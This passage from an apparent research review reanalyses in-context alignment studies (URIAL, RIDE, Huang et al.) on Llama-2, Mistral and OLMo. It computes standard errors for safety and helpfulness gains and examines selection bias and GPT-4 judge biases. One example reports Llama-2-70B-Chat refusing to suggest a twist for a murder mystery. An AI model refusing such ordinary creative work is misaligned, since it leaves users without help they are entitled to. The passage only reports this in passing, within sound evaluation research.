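The effects in the last few sections range from more than two points down to a few hundredths. Putting a refusal in the demonstrations changed the safety of small models by far more than chance could explain. But a different set of test questions could have reversed most of the preamble's effects on ordinary answers and some of the differences between refusal wordings.

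Many of the tests are small:

| Experiment | Test questions | What was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL against plain demonstrations (2023) | 800 ordinary, 200 risky | Nothing |
| Ablations on Llama-2 (2024) | 100 ordinary, 100 risky | Nothing |
| RIDE's comparison of styles (2025) | 50 | 20 demonstrations per style |
| RIDE against URIAL on just-eval-instruct (2025) | About 950 | Nothing |
| Random SkillMix demonstrations on MT-Bench (2024) | 80 | Five random draws |

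Lin et al., Huang et al. and Hua et al. report averages without standard errors. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, the models always chose the most likely token, so running the same prompts again would change the results very little. The main uncertainty comes from the choice of test questions. Huang et al. acknowledge that using only part of some test sets may have affected the variance of their results.

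### A standard error for the refusal sentence

Huang and colleagues publish enough detail to work out the uncertainty for the refusal sentence they added to GPT-4's answer about the stolen money. These are the numbers of answers that got each safety score:

| Model | Refusal sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No | 32 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 58 | 3.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 23 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 67 | 3.88 |
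| Llama-2-13B | No | 21 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 67 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2-13B | Yes | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 81 | 4.36 |

Most answers score either 1 or 5, so the scores are very spread out. On the 7B model, the standard deviation is 1.87 without the sentence and 1.72 with it. If we treat the two sets of 100 scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.87^2}{100}+\frac{1.72^2}{100}}\approx 0.25$$

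A difference is usually called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 7B model's gain of 0.38 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.88, so the scores are compatible with no effect or a large one. The 13B model's gain of 0.52 is significant, at 2.4 standard errors of 0.22 each.

The two results together are better evidence than the 7B result alone. The average gain is 0.45, with a standard error between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on how strongly the two models' results are correlated across questions. The sentence probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

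A standard error of this kind covers only the choice of test questions, not the choice of prompt, and Huang and colleagues tried the refusal sentence in only one prompt. In a separate test with GPT-4's answers, replacing the hash signs and backquotes with ChatML markers lowered the 7B model's safety score from 3.50 to 2.75. That drop is about twice the size of the refusal sentence's effect. Inserting the sentence into all four of their prompts with GPT-4's answers would have shown whether its effect depends on the formatting.

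### Why paired scores would be better

The calculation above treats the scores as if each prompt had received its own 100 requests, but both received the same ones. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, whatever the prompt. Comparing the two scores for each request removes that variation. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the standard error becomes

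$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r\,s_1s_2}{n}}$$

The 7B model's gain would be significant with any correlation above about 0.42. At 0.5, for example, its standard error would fall from 0.25 to 0.18. Huang and colleagues publish only the totals, so we can't calculate the actual correlation.

The totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. On the 7B model, the number of answers scoring 1 or 2 fell from 38 to 28. Perhaps ten answers became safe and none became unsafe, or perhaps 25 became safe and 15 became unsafe. If the sentence had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would then occur about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time.

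Pairing matters even more on MT-Bench, because its questions vary widely in difficulty. With URIAL, Llama-2-7B scored 8.50 on the humanities and 1.55 on mathematics. Differences between subjects alone give the scores a standard deviation of about 2.4, so an unpaired comparison of two prompts on 80 questions would have a standard error of at least 0.38. Hua and colleagues report a smaller difference than that for this model, a gain of 0.23 over URIAL with their three ordinary demonstrations.

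Pairing the published scores by subject reduces the standard error to about 0.16, which makes the gain 1.4 standard errors. The gains for Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B are 1.5 and 1.7 standard errors. With only eight subjects, a gain must be about 2.4 standard errors to be significant, so none of the three is significant by itself. But all three are positive, which is some evidence of a small improvement.

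### Changes of a few hundredths

With demonstrations in the prompt, the preamble changed Llama-2's average score by between −0.11 and +0.06. Huang and colleagues don't publish the spread of the ordinary scores, but we can calculate its minimum. Scores are whole numbers, so a mean of 4.50 has the least spread when half the answers score 4 and half score 5.

On the 13B model without delimiters, adding the preamble lowered helpfulness from 4.50 to 4.46. Even if the individual scores varied as little as these averages allow, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be 0.07, nearly twice the difference. Chance could easily explain this drop, which is part of the evidence for a trade-off between helpfulness and safety at 13B.

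The evidence for a trade-off is stronger on the 7B model, but still inconclusive. Without delimiters, helpfulness fell by 0.11, which is at most 1.7 standard errors. With delimiters, it fell by 0.24. That drop would be highly significant if the standard deviation were as small as possible, but it would be 1.9 standard errors if the standard deviation were 0.9, which is plausible for a five-point scale. Paired scores could settle whether these drops are larger than the noise.

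Averaging the six scores reduces the uncertainty less than averaging six independent scores would. Five of them are ratings of the same 100 answers, and an unhelpful answer will often be shallow and dull too, so those five provide much less information than five separate tests would.

### Which safety differences are clear?

Safety scores are easier to check because we can calculate their largest possible spread. For any given mean, the spread is greatest when every answer scores 1 or 5. The published counts are close to this extreme, so assuming it overstates the standard error only slightly. We make that assumption in the table wherever counts are unavailable. We also assume that RIDE's final tests included about 190 risky requests, the number that would remain if the 50 questions set aside had the same mix as the whole benchmark.

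| Change to a prompt with demonstrations | Model | Gain in safety | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble added, no delimiters | Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| Preamble added, with delimiters | Llama-2-7B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Preamble added, with delimiters | Llama-2-13B | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Durian replaced with a combined-style refusal | Llama-2-7B | 1.36 | 0.19 | 7.3 |
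| Durian replaced with a combined-style refusal | Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Durian replaced with a combined-style refusal | OLMo-7B | 0.65 | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| Combined-style refusal changed to refusal style | Llama-2-7B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Combined-style refusal changed to refusal style | Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| Combined-style refusal changed to refusal style | OLMo-7B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.3 |

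Including a demonstration that refuses a harmful request made all three models significantly safer. The further benefit of the refusal's style was significant only on Mistral, although the other two models changed in the same direction.

The preamble clearly made Llama-2-7B safer when there were no delimiters. The gain with delimiters only just clears the threshold.

### How precise is the comparison of styles?

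RIDE's comparison of tone, structure and length used 20 demonstrations and 50 test questions, which makes 1,000 answers per style. These aren't 1,000 independent results. Each demonstration has its own quirks, which affect all 50 of its answers, and each question affects 20 answers. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of a style's effect across demonstrations, $\sigma_q$ the standard deviation across questions, and $\sigma_e$ the variation that remains. The standard error of the average effect is

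$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{20}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{50}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{1000}}$$

Hua and colleagues report none of these three values. If they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which are invented but reasonable figures, the standard error is about 0.14, and most of it comes from having only 20 demonstrations.

A friendly tone's gain of 1.31 in engagement is much larger than an error of that size, and so are the losses of about a point from structure and from length. The gain of 0.40 in clarity from structure is also fairly reliable. The gain of 0.23 in depth from length is doubtful, and the changes in clarity from tone (0.09) and length (−0.10) could be zero.

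The safety differences are much less certain, because probably only about ten of the 50 questions were risky. The refusal style's advantage of 0.26 over unchanged safety demonstrations could easily depend on one or two of those questions.

### Choosing and measuring on the same questions

Hua and colleagues used the same 50 questions to rank the original demonstrations, find promising styles, compare those styles and search for the best sets of three. This reuse inflates the winners' scores. If 100 sets were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.1, the top-scoring set would score about 0.25 points too high on average.

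The inflation affects the value impacts of the top demonstrations and the finished sets. It affects the comparison of styles less, because Hua and colleagues rewrote all 20 demonstrations and didn't pick the best rewrites, though the plain baseline is slightly inflated.

They then tested the finished sets on the rest of just-eval-instruct, which gives a fairer measure. The table compares the value impacts on the 50 questions with the gains on the remaining questions for Llama-2-7B, relative to a prompt that contains only the preamble.

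| RIDE's set of three | Average gain on the 50 questions | Average gain on the rest, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary demonstrations | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Two ordinary, one combined-style refusal | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Two ordinary, one refusal-style answer | 1.53 | 1.18 |

Each gain shrank by about 0.35 points, but the order of the sets stayed the same. Selection probably explains only part of the drop, because the gains for the set with the refusal-style answer changed unevenly. Its gain in safety hardly changed (2.24 and 2.21), its gain in engagement fell from 1.70 to 0.74, and its gain in depth rose. The two columns may also use different baselines or different mixtures of models. The gains on the new questions are the better estimate of what the prompts can do.

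The tests on other benchmarks aren't entirely separate from the selection, because about 42% of just-eval-instruct comes from AlpacaEval and 8% from MT-Bench. A random sample of 50 questions would contain about 21 from AlpacaEval and four from MT-Bench. That is a small part of either benchmark, so any bias should be slight.

Huang and colleagues' choice of a "best" prompt for each model is another example of selection. The chosen prompts beat the runners-up on just-eval-instruct by 0.01 to 0.04 points, much too little to show which prompt is better. That may be why two of the three chosen prompts then did worse than URIAL on MT-Bench.

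### What does the judge reward?

A difference much larger than the noise can still be misleading if the judge model gives higher scores for something other than a better answer. Engagement is the clearest example. GPT-4's instructions tell it to give higher scores for a human-like tone and don't mention whether the answer is useful, so a friendly tone is almost enough to get the top score.

GPT-4 sometimes scored engagement more strictly than its instructions required. When Llama-2-70B-Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, GPT-4 described the reply as engaging and human-like but gave it only 3 for engagement because it didn't address the question. So the engagement score doesn't measure only tone, and some of the gain from better demonstrations may come from better answers.

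The same example suggests, though it is only one, that an overall impression can affect the separate scores. GPT-4 wrote that neither the chat model's refusal nor the base model's list of ten plot twists contained relevant facts, yet it gave the refusal 3 for factuality and the list 5. It also gave the list 5 for depth and praised its variety, although six of the ten items begin with a statement that the killer "is revealed to be someone who was" something else. GPT-4 gave all five scores in one reply, which makes it easy for an overall impression to influence each of them.

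Human checks give only limited support for the GPT-based scores. Lin and colleagues report that people's choices between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time, and that people approved 94.1% of GPT-4's reasons. But in their human comparisons, on a sample of 100 instructions, 71% to 75% of the results were ties, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have agreed with people about 71% to 75% of the time. The comparisons were also between URIAL and tuned models, so they don't test whether people prefer restyled demonstrations to plain ones. Lin and colleagues adopted separate scores partly because judges of overall quality may favor longer and more polite answers. Hua and colleagues likewise cite 2024 research by Dubois and colleagues on judges' preference for length, and warn that a judge may reward certain styles more than people would.

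Another weakness of Hua and colleagues' experiment is that GPT-4o both rewrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. If GPT-4o prefers writing like its own, restyling would raise the scores even when the answers were no better. Having people or a different company's model score the same answers would help rule this out.

### Could longer answers explain the gains?

Length probably explains more of the gains than Hua and colleagues allow. On the AlpacaEval instructions, their three ordinary demonstrations led to longer answers than URIAL on all three models, and the score rose most where length did:

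| Base model | Words with URIAL | Words with RIDE | Gain in the mean of the five ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 203 | 209 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B | 239 | 264 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 197 | 277 | 0.22 |

These results fall close to a straight line, with a gain of about 0.02 points for every ten extra words. Extended to answers of equal length, the line predicts a gain of only about 0.04 points. Three models are too few to establish this relationship, and they differ in other ways, but the data do little to support the claim that length is irrelevant.

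Mistral-7B shows the same pattern on just-eval-instruct. Its answers averaged 215 words with URIAL and 253, 289 and 305 words with the three RIDE sets, and depth scores rose in the same order, from 3.90 to 4.16, 4.27 and 4.42. A longer answer can be better because it explains more, and the depth score is supposed to reward detail, so this pattern doesn't prove that the judge was biased.

Longer answers don't always score higher, however. On Llama-2-7B, the RIDE set with a combined-style refusal produced answers 27 words longer than URIAL's, but the mean of the five ordinary scores was 0.04 lower. Huang and colleagues also found that their higher-scoring prompts tended to produce shorter answers. GPT-4o evidently doesn't give higher scores when a weak model adds words with little content, as the 7B model did when it copied the length of GPT-4's demonstrations.

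To separate style from length, researchers could write plain and restyled demonstrations with the same facts and word count, then check that the model's answers are also similar in length. If they aren't, the researchers could compare only answers of similar length, but this could introduce a new bias if the two prompts produce long answers to different kinds of question.
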